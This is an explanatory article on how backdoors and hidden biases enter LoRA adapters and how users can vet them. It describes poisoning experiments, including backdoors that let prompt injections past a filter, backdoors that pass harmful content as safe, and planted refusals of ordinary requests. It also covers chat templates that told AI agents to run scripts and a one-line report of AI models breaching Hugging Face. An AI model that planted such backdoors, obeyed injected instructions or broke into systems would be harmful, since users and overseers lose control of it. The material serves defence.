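# Backdoors and hidden biases in parameter-efficient fine-tuning: how they get in and how to vet an adapter

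## What a low-rank adapter is and what can be hidden in one

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) is a family of methods for adapting a large language model by training a small number of added weights while the original weights stay frozen. The added weights are saved in a separate file called an adapter, which a user loads on top of the base model. People publish adapters on public hubs such as Hugging Face, and others download them for tasks such as summarising medical notes or screening incoming messages, without having to train anything themselves. Most of these adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

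People who download an adapter can inspect its weights but seldom know what data it was trained on. Its description may omit a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, or a hidden bias, which is a slant not disclosed in the stated task.

### From full fine-tuning to LoRA

Fine-tuning means training a pre-trained model further on examples of the task at hand. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and its main drawback is the memory it needs. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for each weight it trains, one of the gradient (which indicates how to adjust the weight) and one of the gradient's square. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced low-rank adapters, reports that full fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 takes 1.2 terabytes of GPU memory. Each fine-tuned copy takes 350 gigabytes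 of storage, so a hundred copies need about 35 terabytes.

Their way out rests on a hypothesis: the change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix has a simple structure, even when the matrix is huge. Take one such matrix, W, which turns an input vector h into an output vector Wh. LoRA leaves W alone and learns the change as a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W′ is the adapted matrix. A has r rows and as many columns as W; B has as many rows as W and r columns. The number r is the rank, and α is a constant the trainer picks to set the strength of the change. The model multiplies an input h by W as before. It also multiplies h by A, which reduces it to r numbers, and then by B, which expands them to full length. It then adds the two results. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so the adapter changes nothing until training updates B.

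The change to a matrix is called a low-rank update and is written ΔW = BA, with the factor α/r folded into B. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that dividing by r makes the size of the update depend mainly on α, so a trainer can change the rank without retuning everything else. The stored matrices A and B therefore don't determine an adapter's strength without α, which is in the configuration file. Doubling α doubles the update even when both matrices stay the same.

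A low-rank adapter is much smaller than the model it modifies. A 4096 × 4096 matrix, a common size in models of about 7 billion parameters, holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B each hold 16 × 4096 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or 0.8% of the full matrix. An adapter with such a pair for two matrices in each of 32 layers has 64 × 131,072 numbers, about 8.4 million. That is roughly 0.12% of a 7-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up 17 megabytes and the base model 14 gigabytes. On GPT-3, with rank 4, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes and still matched or beat full fine-tuning on the three tasks they tried.

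Researchers have since proposed dozens of variants. He and colleagues compared 20 of them in more than 3,000 experiments and found that plain LoRA, with well-chosen settings, matches or beats most. Some variants do circulate, though, and Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, a work on detecting backdoored adapters, include these among the types they examine:

- QLoRA stores the frozen base model at 4 bits per weight to save memory and trains an ordinary low-rank update on top.
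- DoRA splits each weight matrix into the lengths and the directions of its columns, and applies the low-rank update to the directions.
- AdaLoRA scores the components of each update during training and drops the least important, so that the rank differs from matrix to matrix.

Prompt tuning trains a few vectors that are inserted into the input as if they were extra words, and prefix tuning does the same at every layer. Neither method changes the weight matrices, so the adapter file contains no A or B matrices, and a tool that screens LoRA matrices cannot read it.

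Because the outputs of the two routes through a LoRA layer are added, anyone can merge the adapter into the base model by computing W′ once and storing it. A merged model runs as fast as the base model, and subtracting the update restores W. Several adapters can be merged into one model by adding their updates together. Merging makes inspection harder because the merged file doesn't store the update separately, and recovering it requires an exact copy of the base weights.

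### Which parts of the model an adapter changes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, which is 4,096 numbers long in the example above. Each layer then revises these vectors in two steps.

The first step, attention, moves information between tokens. It uses four matrices: the query, key, value and output projections (q, k, v and o). The model compares the query vector of one token with the key vectors of the tokens before it. The closer the match, the more the earlier token's value vector contributes to the later token, through the output projection. The second step, the feed-forward part or MLP, works on each token separately. In most current models it has three matrices: the gate and up projections lengthen the vector, and the down projection returns it to its original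 length.

Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, in most experiments q and v. Attaching a pair to all seven is now common; Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, did so in a series of deliberately poisoned adapters. On a model such as Llama 2 7B, a rank-16 adapter on all seven comes to about 40 million numbers, still only some 0.6% of the total. (One trap in the vocabulary: Obidov and Guo (2026), in *LoRAScan*, use "down-projection" for the LoRA matrix A, since it squeezes its input. Elsewhere the word usually means the MLP matrix.)

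### Singular values

Any matrix maps a set of perpendicular input directions to a set of perpendicular output directions, stretching or shrinking each by its own factor. The factors are called singular values, and the input and output directions are called singular vectors.

A two-dimensional example shows how an adapter can amplify a direction that the original weights barely use. Suppose W maps (x, y) to (3x, 0.5y). Its singular values are 3 and 0.5, so it acts strongly along the first direction and weakly along the second. If we add a rank-1 adapter in which A maps (x, y) to y and B maps y to (0, 4y), the update has singular values 4 and 0. The adapted matrix maps (x, y) to (3x, 4.5y), so the second direction is now the stronger one. The output for (1, 0) is still (3, 0), because the adapter has no effect when y is 0.

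A rank-16 update to a 4096 × 4096 matrix has at most 16 nonzero singular values, while the matrix itself can have 4,096. Weight screening measures, among other things, how the update's strength is spread over those 16 values and its overall size, given by the Frobenius norm. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

Real adapters behave somewhat like the toy one. Hu and colleagues measured how strongly a query matrix from the middle of GPT-3 acted along the four directions of a rank-4 update to it. The matrix's strength was 0.32 along those directions, compared with 21.67 along its own four strongest directions and 0.02 along random ones. The update had a strength of 6.91, about 21.5 times the original matrix's strength along the same directions. Hu and colleagues concluded that the adapter amplifies features that the base model had learned but did not emphasise.

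*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) reports a seemingly opposite result. After LoRA training, the adapted matrices contained strong singular directions that resembled none of the base model's, which the paper calls "intruder dimensions". Fully fine-tuned models almost never had them. The two results can both hold if an intruder is a blend of many of the base model's weak directions. An equal mix of 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each of them, so it looks new when compared with them one at a time.

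### Backdoors and hidden biases

Suppose a company downloads an adapter that sorts customer emails into "urgent" and "routine". The adapted model gets 950 of 1,000 ordinary emails right, a clean accuracy of 95%. But the person who trained the adapter also taught it to answer "routine" whenever an email mentions a certain hotel chain. This learned response is a backdoor, and the chain's name is its trigger. The company's test emails never mention the chain, so the test doesn't reveal the backdoor. If someone added the chain's name to 200 urgent emails and the model labeled 196 of them "routine", the attack success rate would be 98%.

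Only urgent emails belong in that second count, since a routine one would be labeled "routine" anyway. The figure also needs a baseline, because an untampered classifier makes mistakes too. When Lelle put a trigger phrase in front of the inputs to an untampered adapter, the "attack" succeeded 1.7% of the time.

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists triggers at the level of characters, words, sentences, grammar, meaning and style, and regards the last three as stealthier. For example, an old-fashioned turn of phrase or a topic can be a trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a trigger as a conditional pattern in the input, which is the safer definition for testers to use.

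The outputs of the matrix A suggest how an adapter can tell triggered inputs from others. In the toy example, A gave zero output for one input direction. Obidov and Guo found that, in 75 backdoored adapters, prompts with a trigger produced unusually large outputs from A, concentrated at a few token positions. Their score for these spikes was typically 1.78 times as high on triggered prompts as on clean ones. So the adapter is also active on ordinary text, where it has a stated task to do, and the trigger adds to that activity.

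A hidden bias is a systematic slant towards or against a group, person, product or view that the adapter's stated task does not disclose. The email sorter might mark messages in imperfect English as routine a little more often than equally urgent messages in fluent English. This can happen without anyone planning it, if the staff who labelled the training emails had the same habit and the adapter learned it from them. The slant needs no trigger and can shift results by a few percentage points across a broad range of everyday inputs. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish backdoors that an input condition activates from a drift in safety behaviour that needs no such condition, and they note that one attack can produce both.

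The line between a backdoor and a hidden bias is sometimes blurred. An adapter that disparages one politician whenever the name comes up fits either description, with the name as the trigger. In practice, the two differ in how they are measured. Measuring attack success rate requires a known trigger and a definite wrong answer, and a slant of three points between two groups of customers may have neither. Finding such a slant takes many paired comparisons, including against the base model, which may already have had it.

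### Why a small update can do a lot

An adapter with 0.12% as many numbers as the model seems able to do only a little harm. Lelle describes this as the implicit assumption in the field, and it has some support. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues from a mathematical model of training, and confirms in experiments, that poisoned data plants backdoors less easily through LoRA than through full fine-tuning. (LoRA did worse against untargeted poisoning, which only aims to make the model perform badly.) Rank also matters. With the same amount of poisoned data, Lelle's backdoor worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and every time at ranks 16 and 32, while clean accuracy stayed between 95% and 97%.

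This offers little reassurance to someone downloading an adapter. A backdoor that works half the time can still do harm, and whoever trains and publishes the adapter chooses its rank and can check that the backdoor works before releasing it.

The percentage is also misleading because it counts the numbers needed to store the update rather than the weights the update changes. The product BA is a full 4096 × 4096 matrix, and adding it to W generally changes all 16.8 million entries. The model applies the changed matrix to every token it reads or writes. With 64 adapted matrices, it applies these updates 64,000 times when processing a thousand-token prompt. Low rank limits how many independent directions the update can act along, but not how strongly it acts along them.

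An adapter does not have to teach the model anything new. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found, mostly in small synthetic models, that fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying capabilities and usually learns a thin "wrapper" over them. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) found that three fine-tuned language models tracked which object is where with the same circuit as the base model, and used it more effectively. The study covered only one task, but its result fits what Hu and colleagues saw in GPT-3.

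A few trained numbers can be enough to change how a model performs. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers (26 bytes) on top of a 7-billion-parameter model, and its score on a set of school maths problems rose from 76% to 91%. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style of answering. The result is limited to maths and to reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a score on its own attempts. Training on worked examples, the usual way to plant a backdoor, reached only 83% with 13 numbers and did best with a million or more, though a million is still only an eighth of the size of the modest adapter worked out above.

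A backdoor has to act only when its trigger is present, but it may not need more room than a plain change of style. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this almost directly in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They had noticed that LoRA adapters trained on several tasks did nearly the same thing to every token, pushing its vector along one fixed direction. So they replaced the adapter with a single trained constant vector, which they added at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model learned to choose risky options when the trigger was present and safe ones when it was not, with close to 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind.

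The condition seems to come from the base model's attention. The added vector changes the last token's query, and the new query matches something found only in the trigger's tokens. When Wang and colleagues restored the base model's original queries in every layer, the backdoor stopped working. They call their evidence for this explanation preliminary, and it covers one task on one model.

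## First checks: where the adapter came from and who could have altered it

An adapter file contains the weights that training produced but no record of how training produced them. Vetting an adapter therefore starts with the people who could have influenced those weights: the publisher, whoever wrote the training examples, the company that ran the training, the maker of the base model, and the makers of any other adapters the user adds. A publisher may pass on a backdoor unknowingly.

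### How tampering can get in

A malicious publisher has the most control. In Lelle's threat model, the publisher chooses the training data and method, tests the adapter as often as they like before release, and writes the description that users read. They cannot change the user's copy of the base model or the software around it. The user can run the adapter on any input but cannot independently confirm who trained it or how.

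Few people would install a whole language model from a stranger when well-known companies give theirs away. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoRATK* that people are less cautious with adapters because adapters are small, easy to swap, and have no central authority to vouch for them. An attacker can attract users with an adapter that performs its task well, and doesn't need to have trained it, since anyone can download a popular adapter, add a backdoor and publish the result. Strong results on the stated task are therefore very weak evidence that an adapter is safe.

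An honest publisher can also produce a backdoored adapter, by training on a dataset that someone else has poisoned. Checking the publisher's identity and reputation won't catch this, because both are genuine. The attacker controls only some of the examples, doesn't choose the rank or the length of training, and can't check before release that the backdoor works. This makes the attack harder, but Lelle found that a few dozen bad examples among several hundred can be enough. If the publisher names the dataset, the user can download and inspect it, but this only helps if it is still the version the publisher used.

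Some publishers use a service to train their adapters. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives the example of Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, which offers LoRA fine-tuning of open models through an online interface. An intruder or a dishonest employee at such a service could add examples to the customer's data or replace the finished adapter, and would have as much control over the result as a malicious publisher. The customer still has the original data and can train a second adapter elsewhere, then compare how the two behave. Comparing the files wouldn't show whether someone tampered with the adapter, because LoRA training starts from random numbers and usually shuffles the examples, so two runs on the same untampered data can give different weights.

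An adapter can also be altered in storage. Large cloud providers store and serve their customers' adapters, according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025). Someone with access to the storage could swap an adapter after the customer has vetted it. The customer can catch this by recording the adapter's hash during vetting and comparing it with the stored file's hash later. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from every byte of a file, so changing even one byte gives a different hash.

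Users can also check the base model against hashes if its maker publishes one for each weight file. A match shows that the user's copy is the one the maker released, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor that was already in the release. Training an adapter on top may not remove such a backdoor.

Many people run a repackaged copy of the base model. Lelle trained adapters on a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 that Unsloth, a community account, had compressed. Constellation Research, quoting a 2026 Hugging Face report, lists Unsloth as the third-largest source of derived models on the hub. A compressed copy has a different hash from the original, so users can only compare it with the hash the repackager published, and they have to trust the repackager as well as the model's maker.

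An attacker's last opportunity comes after vetting, when the user adds a second adapter, such as one for coding. Whoever made that adapter controls part of the combined model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* that a backdoor in one adapter can partly survive merging with a clean one. The user can hash each adapter separately but should also test the combination. If someone else merged the adapters, the user can test only the combination.

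### How many adapters people share

On 8 May 2025, Liu and colleagues counted the adapters that Hugging Face listed for four popular base models. Llama 2 7B had 1,909, of which 1,836 (96%) were LoRA. Two versions of Llama 3 and one of Mistral 7B had between 848 and 936 each. LoRA made up at least 92% of the adapters for each of the four models. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) found that, of 20,834 model descriptions that mentioned exactly one PEFT method, 98.4% named LoRA.

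The hub as a whole hosted "hundreds of thousands" of LoRA adapters in early 2026, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). The researchers built a pool of adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, which had more adapters than any other model at the time. They kept 958 after dropping adapters with no licence information, those not saved in the safetensors format, unusual variants, and a few that were broken or did not fit their stated base model.

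Qwen has since become a larger family. According to the Hugging Face report, as quoted by Constellation Research, 151,448 models are derived from Qwen, and the number grew by roughly 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026. That count includes derived models of every kind, not only adapters, but it suggests how little of the hub anyone could inspect by hand.

### What has turned up in the wild

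Düzgün (2026) reports the broadest search so far in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. On 26 November 2026 he scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, about one in 650,000. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times by the next day. The title overstates the number of victims, since one person can download a file several times and downloading alone did no harm.

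All five used GGUF, a format for running complete models on one's own computer. A GGUF file includes a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model receives. Two of the models came from the same account. Each had a Windows remote-control program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that model-loading software never reads. Their templates were harmless at first, but days later whoever controlled the account replaced them with versions that made the model begin each reply with a command. Running that command would unpack and start the hidden program.

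The other three models came from a second account. When the user's message contained a common phrase, their template inserted a false instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. This is in effect a backdoor with a trigger, but it doesn't involve the weights, so replacing the template would have removed it.

Düzgün's method could not have found a backdoor in the weights. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) reports that the scan read 572,184 chat templates as text, without running any model. Antivirus programs raised no alert on the malicious files, even though these contained ordinary malware.

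Two days before that scan, the security company JFrog described a fake "tuned" version of a small Llama model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains that the model's configuration file pointed to Python code designed to steal passwords and other credentials. The code ran before any weights loaded, but only if the user had allowed the repository to run its own code. That same day, Hugging Face disabled the 13 repositories involved. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

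For a time, a repository could run code even when the user refused that permission. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws that allowed this in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another. In one case, an attacker could change the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two. In another, the library skipped the check when the user loaded files already saved on disk. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0 on 1 May 2026, and the security firm Zafran published the details on 27 July. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, and Hugging Face's security team acknowledged it.

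None of these cases involves behaviour learned in the weights. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have documented a confirmed backdoor in the weights of an adapter that was shared for real use rather than built by researchers for a test.

This is weak evidence that there are none. The large scans don't test for learned behaviour, and a user who never types the trigger sees nothing odd. If someone does type it, a single bad answer looks like an ordinary model error. Liu and colleagues add that people mostly run adapters on their own machines, where no provider monitors the outputs. Backdoors in whole models can also go unnoticed. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed the tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and a user has no obvious way to tell whether the same edit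 also added a backdoor.

The cases above are still somewhat reassuring, because they show criminals who want passwords or computing power using easier methods than changing a model's answers. They are less reassuring for an adapter that screens email or approves payments, where an attacker can profit directly from changing the model's answers.

### What to check before loading

These checks come before anyone loads the adapter, since loading can run code. It is best to download one fixed version of the repository, record the hash of each file and do all the checks on that copy, because the files can change after a review. Anyone who reviewed the repositories with the altered chat templates on 25 November and downloaded them again two days later would have checked a clean template but received a malicious one.

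The first check is the publisher's history, including the age of the account, its earlier work, and whether the official site of the organisation it claims to be links to it. The account behind the hidden Windows program was new and created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models people were expecting. Imitation is common enough to check for. The Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes a wave of fake Qwen2 repositories that mined cryptocurrency, including a popular one that contained no model. Download counts help little, since one of the two models with the hidden program had 1,488 downloads within five days of the account creating its repositories. A long and honest record is better evidence, but it can't rule out a stolen account or poisoned data.

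The next check is the file format. Older PyTorch files use Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program opens them. The safetensors format holds only numbers and a description of how they are arranged, and Düzgün notes that its loader rejects a file with extra bytes at the end. There should be a good reason for an adapter to use any other format. But safetensors only limits what a file can carry besides the weights, and the weights themselves can still contain a backdoor.

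The other files in the repository also need checking. A plain LoRA adapter needs only its weights and a configuration file, so a Python script in the repository or a request to allow custom code is reason to stop. Chat templates need reading even when the weights are in safetensors, because the template is then a separate text file that an adapter's repository can also include. Unless the adapter was trained with a different template, the simplest option is to replace it with the one from the base model's maker. Given the diffusers flaws, it also makes sense to update the loading software and to load the adapter first on an isolated machine with no stored passwords and no network access. These steps can rule out hidden programs and instructions, but they can't rule out harmful behaviour that the adapter learned in training.

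The stated base model is easy to overlook. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) accepted an adapter only if its configuration named the exact model they meant to use it with and its update had a total Frobenius norm above 1. Only 6 of 80 randomly chosen public adapters passed. Most of the failures may not have been mislabeled, since a correctly labeled adapter for a different model also failed. Some were misleading, though. One adapter offered for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3, and another had a norm of 0.02, too small to have a noticeable effect.

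Such a mismatch can go unnoticed because neighbouring versions of a model often have matrices of the same shape, so the adapter loads without an error. When Aharon and colleagues merged a set of adapters, the model's score on school maths problems fell by 9.2 percentage points; when they included the Llama 3 adapter, it fell by 21.7. The wrong base model also makes every later test for tampering unreliable, because the mismatch may cause strange behaviour or keep a backdoor from appearing. A correct match makes those tests meaningful, but Aharon and colleagues point out that an adapter can pass their audit and still contain a backdoor.

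The next check is the training data. If it is a named, public dataset, the user can search it for odd repeated phrases, or for labels that treat similar cases differently, which can be a source of hidden bias. If the training settings are also available, the user can train a comparison adapter. But the publisher's account of the data may be incomplete, since someone who trained on a clean public dataset plus 50 poisoned examples can name the dataset and leave out the examples. Missing information doesn't prove bad intent, because companies often can't release customer data, but it does mean the user has to rely more on the later tests.

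Signatures come last because their value depends on trusting the signer. A publisher signs the hashes of an adapter's files with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder approved exactly those files. This is stronger than comparing a file with a hash shown on the same web page, since an intruder who can replace the file may be able to edit the page too. Mascellino reports that one hub was breached in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems. If the publisher signs on a separate machine and the user gets the public key from somewhere other than the hub, breaking into the hub is not enough to pass off an altered adapter as the original.

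Hashes are useful even without a signature. After Düzgün's report, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but that Ollama, another service for sharing models, still offered one of the files. KIberblick's staff recognised the file by its hash, without having to download it. This check works only for files that someone has already identified as bad.

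A signature can also cover a statement of how the adapter was made, including the hashes of the base model and the dataset. If a training service signs that statement, the publisher can't later name a different dataset without being caught. The user must still trust the service to be honest and secure, and the dataset could still be poisoned, but the user knows which files to examine. If a malicious publisher trains and signs the adapter without such a service, the signature will be valid even though the adapter contains a backdoor.

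## How a backdoor gets into an adapter and travels with it

A signed adapter from an honest publisher can still contain a backdoor if someone slipped bad examples into its training data. In published experiments, a few dozen such examples were often enough to create a backdoor, and the adapter usually still did its stated job almost as well, so people would still have reason to use it. Once an attacker has trained a backdoor, they can also add it to other people's adapters without further training.

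### How a few bad examples teach a conditional rule

The email sorter described earlier learns from emails labelled "urgent" or "routine". Suppose its training data also contains 25 altered copies of urgent emails, each with the hotel chain's name added and the label changed to "routine". The originals are still in the data, labelled "urgent". The text of each copy differs from its original only by the chain's name, so the model can fit both labels only by using the name.

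A toy version shows why so few examples can matter. Suppose the sorter gives each email a score and answers "urgent" when the score is above zero:

score = e + u·t

Here e is the evidence of urgency in the rest of the email, and t is 1 if the email mentions the chain and 0 if it doesn't. The number u starts at zero, and training adjusts it. When t is 0, changing u doesn't affect the score, so emails that don't mention the chain never move u. If all the emails that do mention it are poisoned, they all push u down, and even thousands of clean emails don't push it back up. Clean accuracy hardly changes, because an email without the chain's name still scores e however far u falls.

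The formula may also explain why a backdoor can appear suddenly as the number of bad examples grows. Suppose the values of e for urgent emails are spread evenly from 2 to 4. When u is −1.5, every urgent email that mentions the chain still scores above zero, so the attack success rate is 0%. The rate is 50% when u is −3 and 100% when u is −4.5. The attack therefore has no success until u has fallen some way, and a modest further fall then raises the rate to 100%.

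A real model has to recognise the trigger from tokens that may also occur in ordinary text, rather than from a separate number, and one low-rank update has to hold both the task and the backdoor. Clean examples that resemble the triggered ones can then weaken the backdoor, so finding out how many bad examples are enough takes experiments.

### How many examples it takes

Lelle measured this on an adapter that flags prompt injections, messages that try to override an AI system's instructions. A backdoor in such a filter lets anyone who knows the trigger get an attack past it. The base model was the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and the adapter had rank 16. Lelle added up to 50 poisoned examples to a clean training set of 546. Each poisoned example was an injection placed after a short citation of a technical standard and labeled as harmless. The test set had 116 messages, 60 of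 them injections. Lelle then repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Poisoned examples | Attack success, 1.5B | Clean accuracy, 1.5B | Attack success, 7B | Clean accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 95.7% | 0% | 98.1% |
| 5 | 0% | 97.4% | 25.6% | 97.7% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 96.6% | 85.0% | 96.8% |
| 15 | 31.1% | 94.5% | 96.1% | 97.4% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 96.3% | 100% | 98.3% |
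| 25 | 100% | 95.7% | 100% | 97.4% |
| 50 | 100% | 94.8% | 100% | 97.4% |

The figures for 15 and 20 examples on the smaller model, and for 0 to 15 on the larger one, are averages over three or four runs with different random seeds. The other figures come from single runs.

On the smaller model, one triggered injection in 60 succeeded with 10 poisoned examples, the same as with none. The success rate then rose steeply. With 23 examples it averaged 92% and varied little between runs, and it reached 100% with 25 examples, about 4% of the training set.

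Poisoning the training data barely changed the results of the ordinary test. The clean adapter and the one trained with 25 poisoned examples each classified 111 of the 116 test messages correctly, and the one trained with 50 classified 110. Without the trigger, the first two each caught 55 of the 60 injections, and the third caught 54. This test would give a user no reason to prefer a clean adapter over one with a backdoor that worked every time.

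Between 15 and 22 poisoned examples, the outcome depended a good deal on chance. With 22, success averaged 69%, lower than with 21, and the standard deviation across the three runs was 22 percentage points. Lelle attributes the variation to which injections were among the poisoned examples. That is plausible, but the random seed also determined the adapter's starting weights and the training order, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

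This uncertainty matters most to an outsider who poisons a public dataset and can't test the adapters that others train on it. Some of those adapters may have a backdoor that works a third of the time, and its effects could pass for ordinary mistakes. Others may have no working backdoor, as happened with 5 examples on the smaller model. So suspicious examples in a publisher's dataset are a good reason to distrust the adapter, but they don't prove it has a backdoor.

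Lelle's adapter only had to output one of two words. In 2024, Liu and colleagues got similar results with free text, using Llama 2 7B and two adapters, one for coding and one for maths. They planted a backdoor that inserted one company's name into answers about another company. With poisoned data amounting to 1–2% of the task data, the insertion worked 85% of the time in the coding adapter and 92.5% in the maths adapter. The coding score fell from 19.8% to 19.4%, and the maths score from 30.2% to 29.9%.

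The maths adapter's training set had only about 800 examples, so 1–2% of it is 8 to 16, close to the 10 to 15 at which Lelle's backdoor became reliable in a model of the same size. But the coding set had about 20,000 examples, and 1–2% of that is 200 to 400. Neither study varied the amount of clean data while keeping the task the same, so it is unclear whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their share of the dataset. This matters for searching a dataset by hand, because 15 bad examples are much harder to find among 20,000 than among 800.

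### Other models and other triggers

Lelle's summary of the 7B results gives an attack success rate of 58% with 5 poisoned examples, but that was the best of three runs. The other two reached 3% and 15%, and the average in the table is 26%. The larger model was still easier to backdoor. Its average success rate reached 66% with 7 examples and 96% with 15, while the smaller model needed 23 to pass 90%.

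Lelle's explanation is that a model with more capacity needs less data to learn the backdoor, but two models from one family can't establish a general rule. Li and colleagues reran a range of published fine-tuning attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. Users can safely conclude only that choosing a larger base model gives no protection against a poisoned adapter.

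The 100% success rate at 25 examples also depended on the model family and the trigger. Lelle trained three adapters on Llama 3.2 1B with 25 poisoned examples each, and the backdoor worked 71% of the time on average. Two were fairly reliable, but the third worked only about 30% of the time. On Qwen 1.5B, a longer trigger made of common words averaged 79% over three runs. Clean accuracy stayed around 95% or above in both cases.

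An attacker chooses the trigger phrase, but training determines which part of it the model responds to. With 50 poisoned examples, the Qwen 1.5B adapter also responded to citations of other documents in the same series of standards, 96% of the time on average. Standards from other bodies, cited in the same form, worked only 17% of the time. In the two Llama adapters where the backdoor worked well, trained on the same data, the first word of the phrase, a common English preposition, was enough to trigger it. Openings that began with the same letters worked 84–90% of the time, even when nonsense followed, while other openings worked 6–10% of the time. A backdoor that responds to more than the exact phrase can go off by accident, which the attacker may not want, and is easier for a tester to find.

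The model seems to learn the broader rule gradually. In the Qwen adapter trained with 20 poisoned examples, the exact phrase worked 53% of the time and new citations from the same series worked 26% of the time. With 25 examples, the figures were 100% and 92%. Lelle suggests that the model first comes close to memorising the phrase, then settles on a simpler feature as the training signal gets stronger. These tests can't confirm that because they measured only how the finished adapters behaved.

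### Whether a low rank protects

In Lelle's comparison of ranks, each backdoored adapter had 25 poisoned examples in its training data, and the backdoor was unreliable only at rank 8. One might therefore treat a low rank as a safeguard.

Using a lower rank may offer some protection to someone who trains an adapter on data they can't fully check. The backdoor's success rate was between 52% and 55% in all three rank-8 runs, so its weakness wasn't a fluke of one run, and the lower rank didn't hurt task performance. At rank 16, a similar success rate took 18 or 19 poisoned examples, so halving the rank weakened the backdoor about as much as removing six of the 25 poisoned examples. Lelle didn't try more than 25 at rank 8, and it is quite possible that a few more would have restored the higher success rate.

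Lelle also kept α at 16 throughout, so the factor α/r that scales the update was 2 at rank 8, 1 at rank 16 and 0.5 at rank 32. Because the rank and the scaling changed together, the results don't show how much of the difference came from the rank itself.

An adapter's low rank is no evidence that it is safe. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a public rank-8 adapter that judges whether content is safe and changes only the query and value matrices. The backdoor made the adapter pass harmful content as safe 82% of the time, but its accuracy on the stated task was 95.4%, compared with 93.1% for the original.

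### How well the stated task survives

Adding a backdoor to an adapter can make it worse at its intended task. In a 2025 comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and colleagues took adapters that averaged 87.5% on eight sets of common-sense questions and trained them further on backdoor data alone. The backdoor then worked almost every time, but the task score fell to 41.3%, far below the base model's 70.4% and low enough for any user to notice. When they trained new adapters on task data and backdoor data together, the backdoor worked just as well and the task score was 87.4%.

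So poor performance on the stated task can expose a careless attack, and researchers have found several ways to avoid it. Chen and colleagues attacked three other public adapters besides the safety judge: a general chatbot, one that masks personal details and one that answers medical questions. They didn't have the original training data for any of the four. Two of the backdoored adapters scored slightly higher than the originals on their tasks, and the other two lost less than 1.5 points. Attack success ranged from 67% to 82%. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakLoRA*, report average gains over earlier LoRA attacks of 16.0% in attack success and 16.5% in task performance. (That is a comparison with other backdoored adapters and not with clean ones, so it doesn't show that the task suffered no loss at all.)

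Chen and colleagues' backdoors sometimes activated without the trigger, which the task scores didn't reveal. On inputs without the trigger, the planted behaviour appeared 35% of the time for the chatbot, 34% for the medical adapter and 18% for the adapter that masks personal details. None of the three original adapters ever behaved that way in the same test. Simpler attacks caused considerably more of these accidental activations than Chen and colleagues' method did. Someone who looked only at a benchmark score could miss a fault like this, but might well see it after reading a few hundred of the adapter's answers.

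### One backdoor in many adapters

An attacker can avoid the work of training a separate backdoor for every popular adapter. Liu and colleagues showed this in 2025 by training an adapter that contained only a backdoor and merging it, without further training, with adapters for common-sense questions, medical questions and coding. The planted behaviours were answering requests that the model should refuse, replying with hostility, and refusing ordinary requests.

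| Base model and task | Score, task adapter alone | Score after merging | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
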